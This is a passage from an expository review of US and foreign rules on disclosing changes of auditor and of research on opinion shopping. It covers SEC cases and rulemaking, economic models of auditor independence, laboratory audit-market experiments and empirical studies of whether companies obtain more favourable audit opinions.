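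He also checked what the SEC's encouragement had achieved. Companies gave a reason for 23 of the 54 changes reported in the last five months of 1978, and in 13 of those the reason was that the old accounting firm had dissolved. The other reasons he quotes concern growth, fees and an accountant who had moved to another firm. The sample is small, but these reasons are much like those the AICPA had predicted.

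### Broadview and Wade

Powers reports that 523 public companies changed auditors in 1984, 75% more than in 1981. In May 1985 an SEC commissioner told accountants that the agency thought opinion shopping was increasing. But price competition alone could explain the extra changes. The SEC's firmer evidence came from two enforcement cases.

Broadview Financial, a large savings and loan holding company, had recorded as revenue a $4 million fee from the sale of undeveloped land. Broadview had lent the money for the purchase, and the fee came directly out of the loan, so it was in effect counting its own money as income. It did not tell its auditors where the fee had come from. When they learned the facts, they indicated that Broadview should restate its accounts. Broadview resisted. It approached four other members of the Big Eight, the eight largest accounting firms, and eventually found a firm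 willing to endorse the treatment.

The SEC settled its case against Broadview in April 1985. The company restated its accounts without admitting or denying the allegations. According to Rietberg, the SEC threatened to prosecute the new auditors but took no action against them.

The SEC treated the auditors much more severely in *In re Wade* (1984), the case of the two savings and loan associations that changed audit firms to spread their losses on bond futures. Rietberg reports that the SEC barred two partners of the new firm for three years from any involvement with companies that might file with it, and prohibited the third partner from auditing or consulting for public companies. The statement the SEC considered in 1974 would have required the new auditors to disclose that they never asked their predecessors about the dispute.

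The existing rule did little to reveal a search like Broadview's. A company had to report a disagreement with the auditor it was leaving, but it did not have to mention the other firms it had consulted.

### What the SEC proposed in 1985 and adopted in 1988

In July 1985 the SEC asked for comments on three ways to fill this gap:

1. A company that changed auditors would disclose that it had asked other accountants about a specific accounting issue, or that its new auditor's view differed from the old one's. It would do so even if there had been no "disagreement".
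2. A company would disclose every request for another accountant's opinion on an accounting issue, whether or not it changed auditors.
3. A company that adopted a change in accounting principles would name any accountants it had consulted beforehand.

The comments were overwhelmingly negative. Most respondents thought the profession's own controls were sufficient. If the SEC insisted on acting, they preferred the first option and liked the second least. Yet the second was best suited to the pressure that regulators found hardest to see, which arises when a company gets a favourable opinion from a rival firm, uses it to win the argument, and keeps its auditor. Corporate officers reasonably objected that companies would stop having useful conversations with other accountants if they had to publish them all.

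Meanwhile, the profession revised its own standards. In 1988 the AICPA deleted an ethics rule that required an accountant approached by another firm's client to consult that firm first. The rule was so broad that it could cover a question asked at a cocktail party, and accountants sometimes found it impractical to follow.

A newer auditing standard, SAS 50, adopted in 1986, was more specific. It applies when a company asks an accounting firm that is not its auditor how to treat a transaction. The firm should consider who is asking, why, and what they intend to do with the answer. It should then make sure it understands the transaction's substance as well as its form, review the relevant accounting principles, look for precedents if appropriate, and consult the company's continuing auditor. The standard specifies what any written report must contain. From January 1986, firms in the AICPA's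 section for auditors of public companies also had to set standards for such advice and have other firms review how they applied those standards.

SAS 50 could have helped in a case like Broadview's, because a firm that spoke to the existing auditor might have learned where the $4 million came from. But investors learn nothing from it, and it depends on the good faith of a firm that may be hoping to win the client.

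The SEC published detailed proposals in June 1987 and adopted an amended version in April 1988. The main additions were the reportable events and the disclosure of advice from the incoming auditor. Other parts of the package, such as the disclosure of past opinions and of the audit committee's approval, had been in force since the 1970s. The SEC dropped a proposal that would have required a company to disclose consultations with other accountants whose views differed materially from its new auditor's. Of all the proposals, this one would have most directly exposed a search like Broadview's. The final version also left out the second and third options of 1985.

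The SEC shortened the deadlines too. In 1971 a company had to report a change of auditor within ten days after the end of the month in which it hired the new one, so a change made on the first of the month could stay out of the public record for almost six weeks. In January 1977 the SEC set a limit of 15 calendar days, after first proposing ten. In April 1988 it proposed shortening the deadlines for both the company's report and the auditor's letter, and requiring companies to file the letter within 48 hours of receiving it. It later cut the limit for the report to five business days, and in 2004 to the present four.

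### Whether auditors should notify the SEC themselves

A filing deadline has little effect if the company never files. In Release 165, the SEC had suggested only that an auditor who knew of a missing report should consider writing to the company and copying the SEC. At a meeting in March 1988, two participants proposed that auditors notify the SEC in writing whenever they stopped auditing a public company.

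The SEC's chief accountant, Edmund Coulson, took up the idea in a letter to the AICPA (SEC, 1988). He wanted notices only where a company had failed to file its report or its auditor's letter, since otherwise his staff would receive many uninformative ones. The SEC's lawyers had told him that the agency had no express authority to require such notices, so he asked the AICPA to consider whether professional standards already implied a duty to send them. The notices would not need to contain anything confidential, because the auditor could simply state when it had left or when it had sent the company its letter.

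In June the AICPA (1988) replied that it preferred notice of every departure. It argued that selective notice would make hundreds of accounting firms check whether their former clients had complied, which the SEC was better equipped to do. Its lawyers also warned that an auditor might be sued for defamation if it reported a former client, or sued by shareholders for failing to report if it stayed silent in the belief that the client had filed. The AICPA expected almost all such claims to fail but did not want its members to pay to defend against them. This objection has some force, because an auditor that always sends the same bare notice accuses nobody.

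The AICPA proposed to impose the duty through the membership rules of its section for auditors of public companies, whose members audited over 90% of those companies. In *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*, a memo to the SEC's chairman, Coulson (1988) wrote that these members made up less than half of the accounting firms practising before the SEC, so the SEC would hear nothing when a company left one of the other firms. He preferred changing the auditing or ethics standards, which bound every auditor. He also noted that Congressman Wyden might propose legislation.

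The AICPA's approach seems to have prevailed. The SEC's inspector general noted that by 2003 the AICPA required auditors to notify the SEC when an engagement ended. Congress imposed a direct duty in 1995, but only for certain illegal acts.

### Rietberg's case for settling the dispute

Rietberg thought the 1988 rule was more of the same remedy that had already failed. In his view, companies shop for opinions because there is often no authoritative answer on how to account for an unusual transaction. The board that set accounting standards took months or years to issue each pronouncement, and it could not foresee every variation. As long as the answer depends on the auditor, a company can gain by switching auditors. Disclosure makes the switch more embarrassing but does not remove the gain.

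He proposed a network of regional Accounting Issue Inquiry Centers, regulated by the SEC. An auditor facing a disputed transaction would submit the facts, and a team of four or five people would rule within days or weeks. Accountants would serve alongside members from banking, universities, investment research and the SEC, usually for two years. Filing fees and dues from accounting associations would pay for the work.

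The model was the letter ruling, in which the US tax authority tells one taxpayer how the law applies to one set of facts. A centre's ruling would bind the company regardless of who audited it. If a centre had ruled that the manufacturer must consolidate its research subsidiary, the company would have gained nothing from the second firm's more convenient view. Its auditor would have had less reason to fear dismissal, and the ruling would have protected the auditor from liability for following it. Other auditors could consult the published rulings, but the centres could decide later cases differently.

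Rietberg anticipated several objections. If companies avoided the centres for fear of losing, the law could make them and their auditors liable for failing to submit a question their peers thought they should have. If too many cases arrived, the centres could raise the fee or decline to hear some. Two centres might answer the same question differently, but he thought this might be useful as an experiment.

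The scheme would have worked best for honest disputes over difficult questions. It would have done less about a company like Broadview, which hid the key fact, because a centre could rule only on the information it received. The SEC did not set up the centres, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked. Rietberg also undervalues the footnote that survived from 1976, which removes part of the gain from switching auditors without anyone having to decide who was right.

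### The Canadian, British and European rules

Other countries have relied more on shareholders, auditors and courts. McConnell wrote in 1981 that in England and most of Canada, shareholders had to approve the choice of auditor, and an auditor whom managers wanted to remove could argue its case to shareholders at the annual meeting. At several English companies, shareholders had made managers keep an auditor the managers had tried to drop over an accounting dispute. The American rules allowed the old auditor only a short comment in the proxy statement.

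The modern rules differ mainly in who has to explain an auditor's departure. Canada's securities regulators require a "reporting package" under National Instrument 51-102. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a statement from the auditor. Article 38 of the EU's 2006 Audit Directive, which member states put into their own law, restricts dismissal itself.

| Rule | Who must speak | To whom | What is forbidden |
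|---|---|---|---|
| US, Item 304 | The company, which must ask its old auditor for a letter | The SEC and the public | No ground for dismissal |
| Canada, National Instrument 51-102 | The company, which must ask its old and new auditors for letters | Securities regulators and the public | No ground for dismissal |
| UK, Companies Act 2006 (listed companies) | The departing auditor, which must give its reasons | The company, which must pass them on to shareholders; the public register of companies; the audit regulator | Removing an auditor over a difference of opinion on accounting or audit procedure, which the law treats as unfair to shareholders |
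| EU, Audit Directive, Article 38 | The company and the auditor, if the auditor leaves during its term | The national authority that oversees auditors | Dismissing an auditor without proper grounds, which do not include a difference of opinion on accounting treatment or audit procedure |

Canada's rule is the closest to Item 304 and defines a disagreement in much the same way, but it is stricter in some respects. The audit committee or the board must review the old auditor's letter, and the company must issue a press release if there is a disagreement or another reportable event. If the company does not file the package, the auditor must inform the regulator. This last requirement is very nearly the selective notice that Coulson asked for in 1988 and the AICPA rejected as too risky for its members.

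In the UK, the departing auditor of a listed company writes its own statement without waiting for the company's. A company that wants to keep the statement from shareholders must persuade a court that the auditor is using it to give needless publicity to defamatory material. Managers therefore don't control the explanation shareholders receive. But a dismissed auditor can only report what it was told or suspects about why it was dismissed, which was one of the objections to the SEC's 1971 proposal. It may also prefer a bland explanation to a quarrel with a former client.

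Unlike the Canadian and American rules, Article 38 directly forbids a company from dismissing its auditor over a disagreement, as an opinion shopper does. But a company can nearly always find another ground, such as the fee, or wait until the auditor's term ends and appoint a different firm, which is not a dismissal. The explanations go to the authority that oversees auditors, and the article does not require anyone to publish them. The UK wrote the same prohibition into its company law. A shareholder there can go to court but would have to show why the company removed the auditor. Under the American rule, nobody has to show this, because a company must report a disagreement whether or not it led to the dismissal.

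## What models and laboratory markets predict about disclosure

The SEC hoped that a company would hesitate to dismiss its auditor if it had to report their dispute. The company's choice depends on how much it could gain from a new auditor and how much the disclosure would hurt it. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1980s, and some have paid volunteers to act it out in laboratory markets.

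### When disclosure deters a switch

Suppose an auditor refuses to give a clean opinion. A company that cares only about money will replace the auditor if

*pG* > *s* + (1 − *q*)*D*

Here *p* is the chance that the new auditor agrees with the company, and *G* is what the company gains from a clean opinion. *s* is the ordinary cost of switching, including the time spent explaining the business to a new firm. *D* is the loss the company suffers if the disagreement is disclosed, and *q* is the chance that the disagreement goes unreported. The left side is the expected gain from switching, and the right side is the expected cost.

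In an invented example, *G* = 10, *s* = 2 and *D* = 4, in millions of dollars, and *p* = 0.5. The expected gain is 5. If companies report every disagreement (*q* = 0), switching costs 6 and the company keeps its auditor. If half of all disagreements go unreported (*q* = 0.5), the expected cost falls to 4 and the company switches. The expected gain and cost are equal at *q* = 0.25, so the rule no longer deters the company from switching once more than a quarter of disagreements go unreported.

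The size of *D* matters just as much. If *D* were below 3, even perfect reporting would not deter the company. Part of *D* is the price of the next audit. In *Auditor-Client Disagreements, Auditor Resignations, And Audit Fees Charged By Successor Auditors*, Lei, Zhou and Wang studied auditor changes from 2003 to 2016 and found that new auditors charged more to companies that had disagreed with their previous auditors.

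A company can also raise *p* by asking the new firm for its view before hiring it. If the answer is a definite yes, *p* is 1 and the expected gain is 10, so *D* would have to exceed 8 to deter the switch. This was true of the savings and loan associations in the Wade case, whose new auditors had agreed before being hired to spread the losses. This is a good argument for making companies disclose the incoming auditor's advice, as the SEC did in 1988, because it discourages switching when the company is surest of getting its way.

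### What the auditor stands to lose

The inequality leaves out the auditor, which may give in before the company has to decide. In a paper on auditor independence, low first-year fees and disclosure regulation, DeAngelo (1981) explained why an auditor might give in. According to Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, she assumed that an auditor learns about a client in the first year, so later audits cost it less, and that accounting firms bid against one another whenever a client changes auditors.

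Suppose that a company's first audit by any firm costs that firm $120,000 to perform, a second audit by the same firm costs it $100,000, and changing firms costs the company $10,000. In the second year, a new firm would have to charge $120,000, so the existing auditor can charge almost $130,000 without losing the client, for a profit of about $30,000. Firms know this when they bid for the first year, so competition drives the first fee down to $90,000, which is $30,000 below cost. The auditor breaks even over the two years.

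Regulators blamed low-balling, the practice of charging a low first fee, for making auditors compliant. DeAngelo disagreed, arguing that by the second year the initial loss is a sunk cost, which the auditor's decisions about the accounts can't change. The client's bargaining power comes from the $30,000 the auditor still expects to earn and would lose if dismissed.

But the auditor's other clients may leave if it is caught approving false accounts. Suppose a tenth would leave, each worth the same $30,000. A firm with 200 other clients would then lose $600,000, so giving in to save one client pays only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. A firm with ten other clients would lose just one of them, so giving in pays unless discovery is certain. DeAngelo compared these future profits to a bond that the auditor forfeits if it cheats, and concluded that large firms should be more independent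 than small ones. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of how individual audit offices treat their larger clients, also suggests that reputation matters. Among companies at risk of failure, the larger ones were more likely to get going-concern opinions, although losing them would presumably have cost the office more.

Simunic and Stein thought the theory depended too heavily on its assumptions. Nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year, and DeAngelo paid little attention to why some companies want a stricter audit than others.

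In this theory a disclosure rule acts as a cost of switching auditors. If investors distrusted every company that changed auditors, and this cost each company another $10,000, the existing auditor could charge $140,000 in the second year and audit firms would bid $80,000 for the first. The rule would increase both low-balling and what an auditor loses if dismissed. It would also make dismissal more expensive for the client, so the effect on independence could go either way. A rule that hurts only companies with something to report avoids most of this problem because the price of an ordinary audit stays the same.

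### When a client can buy agreement

Expected future profit gives a client power over its auditor only if the client's threat to leave is believable. In the multi-year model in *Audit Pricing and Independence* (Magee and Tseng, 1990), this depends largely on whether auditors disagree about the right accounting treatment. If every competent firm would refuse the client's preferred treatment, the client gains nothing by leaving, so *p* in the inequality is zero and the auditor can safely refuse too. If some firms would accept the treatment, the auditor may lose the client by refusing and has to weigh that loss against the penalty for a false report.

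This kind of bargaining can also raise the audit fee, because a client that gains from a favourable report can share the gain by paying the auditor more than the audit would otherwise cost. An unusually high fee may therefore be a sign that the auditor has given in, which complicates the regulators' view that low fees are the danger.

The model supports part of Rietberg's case for inquiry centres. A binding ruling on a disputed transaction would bring *p* close to zero, which would deter the company from switching auditors no matter how small the penalty for disclosure was.

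### What investors conclude from a change of auditor

*D* depends on what investors think a change of auditor means, and they may draw conclusions from an auditor's departure even if the company discloses no disagreement. Dye (1991) started from this point in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*. He first considered a company and an auditor that know the same things about the company's finances and can convey them through the accounts. He found that, under quite general conditions, such a company never replaces its auditor.

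A standard argument suggests that companies can't hide bad news by dismissing their auditors. If three companies worth 10, 6 and 2 all dismissed their auditors before those values were revealed, investors would price each company at the average, 6. The company worth 10 would therefore keep its auditor. The other two are worth 4 on average, so the company worth 6 would keep its auditor too. Investors would then know that any company that dismissed its auditor was worth 2, so the worst company would gain nothing by doing so.

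The result changes if the company knows more than its auditor and the accounts reflect only what the auditor knows. The company is then more likely to replace its auditor the more favorable its own information is and the less favorable the auditor's is. Accountants in the 1980s defended this kind of switch as an honest search for a second opinion. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, drew on Dye's idea to study companies that moved between offices of one accounting firm, and concluded that most opinion shopping through such moves was of this honest kind.

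Dye's second result complicates the case for disclosure, because a company that is right about its own health faces the same penalty as one that is hiding losses. It can defend itself only if the filing goes beyond reporting the disagreement and gives investors enough detail to judge the argument.

A company that switches auditors can get a more favourable report without having sought one. *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* models a company that puts its audit out to tender, where the current auditor knows better than the rival how much work the audit needs. The current auditor asks a high price for a difficult client, so the rival tends to win the clients whose difficulty it has underestimated, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Companies that switch in this model pay less on average and are more likely to get a favourable report. An observer who saw only the lower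 fee and the better report might wrongly conclude that the company had shopped for a favourable opinion.

Teoh (1992) examined how investors' reactions to auditor switches affect the auditor's independence. In her model, managers can dismiss an auditor to avoid an unfavourable opinion, and investors see the dismissal and try to infer its cause. If a dismissal would lower the share price enough to hurt the company, the auditor need not fear the threat. But the price may not fall, because the reaction depends on what investors already believed. A dismissal after a clean opinion may be the first hint of trouble. After a qualified opinion, investors already know about the trouble, and a dismissal may suggest that managers expect another firm to be satisfied. Ha took up the same idea in a dissertation, *The information content of auditor switches*, and argued that some switches may be good news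 because they signal managers' confidence.

Mandatory disclosure can help companies that switch auditors for reasons other than a dispute. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 companies, suppose that 100 have a dispute with their auditor and 50 of them switch, while 45 of the other 900 switch for reasons such as the fee. Without disclosure, investors could infer that slightly more than half of the 95 switches followed a dispute. If every company reported honestly, the 45 would be cleared of suspicion. If half of the 50 companies that switched after a dispute concealed it, 70 companies would deny having had one, and 25 of those denials, or 36%, would be false. Companies that conceal disputes therefore make honest denials less believable.

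### Why both sides may settle or rename the dispute

If disclosing a disagreement would hurt a company, the company has a reason to avoid disagreements as well as a reason to keep its auditor. It can drop the accounting treatment that the auditor objects to, which is what the SEC wanted. It can also persuade the auditor to accept the treatment, in which case the auditor stays and the company has nothing to file.

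Extending the earlier example shows when this happens. The auditor expects to earn another 3 if it keeps the company as a client, but agreeing to the treatment would cost it 11 in expected fines, lawsuits and lost business. The company can compensate the auditor with a higher fee or extra consulting work, so the two will reach a deal if their combined gain from agreeing is more than 11.

| | No rule (*q* = 1) | Half of disputes reported (*q* = 0.5) | All disputes reported (*q* = 0) |
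|---|---|---|---|
| Company's net gain from switching | 3 | 1 | −1, so it would not switch |
| Most the company would pay for its auditor's agreement | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Future profit the auditor saves by agreeing | 3 | 3 | 0, since it would keep the client anyway |
| Combined gain from agreeing | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Outcome | The company switches | The auditor gives in | The company accepts the auditor's treatment |

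In this example, a half-enforced rule replaces a visible change of auditor with a concession by the auditor that outsiders won't hear about. The rule makes switching expensive enough that the company will pay more to avoid it, but still attractive enough for the threat to switch to work. Full reporting removes that threat. The outcome depends on the numbers: if agreeing cost the auditor 9, it would give in under all three arrangements, and if it cost 13, it would never give in. A fall in reported disagreements after a rule is tightened could therefore mean that either companies or auditors are behaving better.

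It could also mean that auditors are giving in more often, or that companies are calling their disputes discussions and using Item 304's exception for differences that new facts resolved. The former auditor may not object, because a public dispute could alarm its other clients. In the model, renaming disputes raises *q*. A harsher penalty for disclosure gives companies more reason to rename them, so *q* and *D* may rise together and partly offset each other.

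Auditors may give way to managers without noticing. King pointed out in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases* that managers can immediately pressure an auditor who disagrees, whereas the penalties for wrongly agreeing are uncertain and may come years later. Prior research cited in *Client Characteristics and the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors* suggests that an auditor's tactics in negotiating with a client can also affect the published accounts.

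Some evidence suggests that auditors have less to fear than these models assume. In *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence* (2014), a field study, experienced auditors recalled past disputes with clients. In most disputes where the auditor conceded nothing, the relationship was unaffected or became stronger. This probably understates the risk, because people may more readily remember the times they stood firm and it turned out well, but it does show that clients often stay after losing an argument.

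### Audit markets in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely observe how much an auditor expects to earn from a client or what it privately believes about the accounts, but in a laboratory they can set both. In *A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence and "Lowballing"*, Schatzberg and Sevcik (1994) ran 16 markets in which several sellers, playing auditors, dealt with several buyers over multiple periods. Audits varied in cost and quality, and a seller and buyer who had already worked together knew more than outsiders about how cost and quality would change.

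Low-balling was strong, although the exact prices mostly did not match the model. Sellers reported untruthfully only when the extra future profit exceeded the extra cost of misreporting. This supports the basic trade-off in DeAngelo's theory, at least for people playing for money under rules they have been taught. Because the prices mostly did not match, precise thresholds, including the 25% in the example above, may not be reliable.

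*Experimental Evidence of Differential Auditor Pricing and Reporting Strategies* (Calegari, Schatzberg and Sevcik, 1998) studied prices and reports together in a laboratory market. *A reexamination of behavior in experimental audit markets* (Schatzberg, Sevcik and colleagues, 2005) extended that market to test hypotheses based on Magee and Tseng's model. When participants playing auditors saw a low outcome, they could report it truthfully, or report it as high and profit at the expense of outside investors. The experimenters varied the economic penalties and took account of each participant's level of moral reasoning.

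Surprisingly, participants with higher moral reasoning were more likely to misreport and to charge premium fees. The difference shrank as the penalties rose. One possible explanation is that these participants were better at cooperating, and the client was the person they could cooperate with. If so, choosing more principled auditors might do less for investors than raising the penalty for a false report.

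Unlike these experiments, Dopuch, King and Schwartz's *Independence in Appearance and in Fact* (2004) tested disclosure, though for a different SEC rule, which makes companies disclose what they pay their auditors for other services. The study used 72 business students as investors, six in each of 12 sessions. Each session had 15 two-minute trading days. Every day a computerised auditor reported the value of an asset, the investors traded shares in it, and the true value was then revealed.

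In half of the sessions the auditor was unbiased, and its report was too low by 10, exactly right, or too high by 10. In the others it was biased, and its report was exactly right or too high by 10 or 20. The students did not know which auditor they had. Some were told nothing about it, and the rest read one of two messages, either of which could be misleading. Some of them read that the auditor sold no other services to its client and that people commonly expected such auditors to be unbiased. The others read that it did sell other services and that people commonly expected such auditors to be biased.

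When the message was misleading, investors judged the auditor less accurately and share prices were further from their predicted values. Investors who received a correct message did no better than those who had received no news. By the third or fourth day, investors had seen enough errors to identify the auditor with certainty, but many kept their wrong belief.

The experiment shows how a false report of "no disagreements" could do harm by reassuring investors who might otherwise have been careful. It is weaker evidence that disclosure has no benefits. The students learned the true value every two minutes, so an accurate message added little, whereas real investors may wait years to find out that a profit was false. The messages also told the students what people commonly believed about such auditors, which an Item 4.01 filing does not.

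Students in a laboratory have no professional licence to lose, no partners to answer to, and little chance of meeting the same client again. Experiments with them can show whether people respond to given incentives, but not how strong those incentives are in practice. The experiments also left out the former auditor's letter, the most distinctive part of Item 304. Estimates of *p*, *q* and *D* have to come from real companies and their filings.

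## Whether companies succeed in shopping for audit opinions

A disclosure rule has little opinion shopping to deter unless companies can expect a better opinion from a new auditor. Early research on US companies suggested that they could not. Later researchers used a better comparison and found that companies do get more favourable opinions by choosing when to change auditors, but researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

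### Why the early studies found no gain

Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies that changed auditors after a qualified opinion were no less likely to receive another than those that kept their auditor. Krishnan (1994) found that auditors had been stricter with the companies that later left them than with other clients, which gave those companies a motive to shop, but their new auditors' opinions were no more favourable. According to *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014), Smith (1986) suspected shopping in only five of 139 auditor changes that followed an unfavourable opinion. *Do Publicly Traded Companies Engage in Opinion Shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024) cites Smith's paper as evidence that shopping can succeed, but at most those five cases could support that claim.

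Some researchers compared the opinions that companies received before and after changing auditors. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, argued that this comparison cannot detect shopping. A company deciding whether to dismiss its auditor considers whether another firm would give it a better opinion this year than its current auditor would, regardless of last year's opinion.

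Suppose that 100 companies change auditors in a year when business is bad. Fifty of them had unfavourable opinions before the change and 50 have them afterwards, but 65 would have received one if they had stayed with their old auditors. Changing auditors then reduced the number of unfavourable opinions by 15, even though the total is the same as before. A researcher has to estimate the figure of 65, because it describes audits that never took place.

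The early studies also overlooked companies that shopped for an opinion but did not switch auditors. A company may consult other firms, learn that they would be stricter, and keep its current auditor for that reason.

### Estimating the opinion a company did not receive

In a study of British companies published in 2000, Lennox worked out a way to estimate the missing opinions, and he applied it to American companies two years later. He begins with a statistical model that estimates each company's probability of receiving a modified opinion, based on last year's opinion, its profits, debts, size and growth, and whether it has a new auditor. The model allows new auditors to weigh these facts differently from auditors who have stayed.

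He then calculates two probabilities for every company in the sample. *P*₀ is its chance of a modified opinion if it keeps its auditor, and *P*₁ is its chance if it dismisses the auditor. Each company made only one of these choices, so the other probability is hypothetical. Finally, he tests whether companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors when *P*₀ was higher than *P*₁. If they were, Lennox concludes that they shopped successfully.

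In his American data, if a company's last opinion was clean, a new auditor was slightly stricter than the old one would have been, adding 0.17 to the score. If the last opinion was modified, the new auditor was much more lenient, taking 0.68 off the score. The table converts these figures into probabilities for two invented companies.

| | *P*₀, keeps its auditor | *P*₁, dismisses its auditor |
|---|---|---|
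| Troubled company, modified opinion last year | 50% | 25% |
| Healthy company, clean opinion last year | 2.3% | 3.4% |

The troubled company halves its risk by changing auditors, while the healthy one would do slightly better to stay with its current auditor. If each company does what lowers its risk, both are shopping in Lennox's sense, but only the troubled company has to file anything under Item 304.

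### US dismissals from 1996 to 1998

Lennox's American sample contained 19,273 annual opinions. About 7% were modified, nearly always because the auditor doubted that the company would survive. He excluded resignations by auditors, since a company that shops for an opinion dismisses its auditor, and this left 828 dismissals.

Companies were significantly more likely to dismiss their auditors when they stood to get a better opinion by doing so. They stood to gain in 142 of the 828 dismissals (17%), which Lennox attributed to opinion shopping. These companies reduced their chance of a modified opinion by an average of 18 percentage points, while the other 686 increased theirs by almost 2 points. Across all 828, the average improvement was only about 1.7 points, which helps explain why researchers who had treated all auditor changes alike saw no gain.

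The 17% probably overstates how many companies meant to shop. Some that dismissed their auditors over fees would have improved their chances by accident. If about 7% of all companies stood to gain from a change, which is a guess based on the share of modified opinions, some 58 of the 828 dismissals would fit the pattern by chance. That would leave about 84 dismissals, or 10%.

The timing of the dismissals supports Lennox's reading. Those he attributed to shopping came an average of 49 days before the end of the fiscal year, compared with 105 days for the others. He suggests that a company shopping for an opinion may wait until it is fairly sure what its auditor will say, may want to leave the new auditor little time to find problems, or may need longer to find a willing firm. Lennox thought regulators might ban late changes of auditor. Such a ban would also prevent late changes made for good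 reasons, and a company in trouble may have several such reasons.

Companies gave a reason for only 163 of the 828 dismissals, most often that they wanted a lower fee. Lennox repeated the test without these companies and got much the same result. This is some evidence that he had not mistaken a search for lower fees for opinion shopping, although the companies that gave no reason may also have wanted a lower fee.

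Lennox also used the statements about audit committees that Item 304 requires. At companies that had a committee, the committee approved 38% of the dismissals he attributed to shopping and 65% of the others. A committee that did not approve a dismissal may have objected to it or may have played no part. Lennox used the number of meetings to distinguish these cases, and concluded that committees were objecting. Independent members were also more likely to leave a committee that had objected. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have removed them. These filings don't show how often committees prevented dismissals, because a company that keeps its auditor doesn't file one.

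### Going-concern opinions after 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, might have ended opinion shopping. It created the PCAOB and made independent audit committees, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. Choi and his co-authors tested whether companies could still avoid a going-concern opinion by shopping for an auditor.

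The researchers also wanted to know whether the new auditor sincerely took a different view or gave way under pressure. Either would improve the company's audit opinion. But an auditor that gives way on the opinion will probably give way on other matters too, so the quality of the company's accounts should fall.

In the 2014 version of their paper, Choi and colleagues used 30,333 annual observations of US companies from 2004 to 2012, including 2,524 changes of auditor. They classed 1,004 of the changes (40%) as shopping. Of the companies that shopped, 83 (8%) replaced a going-concern opinion with a clean one, compared with 1% of those that changed auditors for other reasons. Most companies in both groups got the same type of opinion as the year before, so "successful" shopping here usually means a lower predicted risk, not a visible improvement.

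The accounts did get worse. The researchers measured this with discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on accounting judgments rather than cash, adjusted for industry norms. Large accruals in either direction suggest that managers are adjusting the results. Other things being equal, these accruals came to 8.9% of total assets at companies classed as shoppers and 4.0% at those that changed auditors for other reasons. The shoppers were also more likely to restate their earnings downwards later, and they paid their new auditors about 6% more.

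Choi and colleagues concluded that these companies had paid for a less independent auditor, which is possible in Magee and Tseng's model. They considered whether the higher fee might pay for extra work on a risky client, but thought extra work would have improved the accounts. The fee could also cover the risk of being sued, which an auditor can charge for without doing more work.

The published version of the study covers only distressed companies (those with a loss or negative operating cash flow). It has 11,628 annual observations of about 3,560 companies. The researchers estimated that 57% had shopped for opinions, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). Of these, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the rest.

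The 57% figure is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers counted a company as a shopper if it stayed with its auditor or switched, whichever gave it the lower predicted chance of a going-concern opinion. If staying gave half of all companies the lower chance and switching gave it to the other half, companies that ignored the likely opinion would still be counted as shoppers half the time. The definition also explains part of the gap between 16% and 28%, because it counts only companies that chose the lower risk as shoppers.

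Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of those that had shopped for an opinion had received a clean one, compared with 19% of the others. An auditor isn't required to predict bankruptcy, but investors in the shopping companies were much less likely to have been warned.

Among companies that shopped for opinions, only those that changed auditors were more likely than non-shoppers to have misstated accounts. The researchers' explanation, which is close to DeAngelo's theory, is that a new auditor has more to lose if the client leaves because it has not yet recovered the cost of getting to know the client. They also found that shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, soon after the PCAOB began its work, and then returned to its earlier level.

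Desai and colleagues applied Lennox's method to distressed US companies from 2004 to 2015. They too found that companies with a going-concern opinion succeeded in shopping for a clean one the following year. This was more common among companies that moved to firms outside the Big 4, the four largest accounting firms. That fits DeAngelo's argument that an accounting firm with more clients has more to lose by giving in to one of them. But small firms may also take on these companies because the Big 4 will not.

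### Opinions on internal control

Since 2004 many companies have also needed an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. The auditor must give an adverse opinion if it finds a material weakness that is still uncorrected at the end of the year, but need not do so for a significant deficiency. Competent auditors can disagree about whether a problem is a material weakness or a significant deficiency.

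In *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) examined whether Big 4 clients shopped for internal control opinions from 2005 to 2011. Of the 11,361 annual observations, about 4% had adverse opinions and 322 had auditor dismissals. Using Lennox's method, the researchers found that companies would have received adverse opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to keep or dismiss their auditor.

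When the researchers looked only at moves from one Big 4 firm to another, just one of their two measures of shopping still showed a significant effect. The evidence of shopping was strong for the 85 dismissals in the second half of the fiscal year and much weaker for the 237 earlier ones, which agrees with what Lennox had found in the 1990s.

Shopping was also concentrated in cities where accounting firms competed closely. One measure of competition was the gap between the auditor's share of local audit fees and its nearest rival's. Where the gap was small, a company that wanted to leave could easily find a comparable firm. More competition among auditors, which regulators often want, also gives a company more firms to ask for a favorable opinion.

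The number of material weaknesses reported fell from 629 in the first year of these reports to 141 in 2011, and regulators wondered whether auditors had become less thorough. Newton and colleagues found no sign that growing success at opinion shopping caused the decline, since the effect of shopping was about as strong before 2008 as after.

They also tested for shopping over going-concern opinions. They found it before Sarbanes-Oxley, as Lennox had, but not afterwards, which contradicts the findings of both Choi's and Desai's teams. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the disagreement. Fewer than 1% of the observations in the study of Big 4 clients involved a going-concern opinion, so there were few cases that could show an effect. The other two teams studied distressed companies, or included many of them, and did not limit their samples to clients of the largest firms.

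### Changing the partner or the office

Companies can also shop among the partners of one accounting firm, a practice that Item 304 does not cover. American data on this were scarce, but in China the partners in charge sign the audit report, so researchers can see when one partner replaces another.

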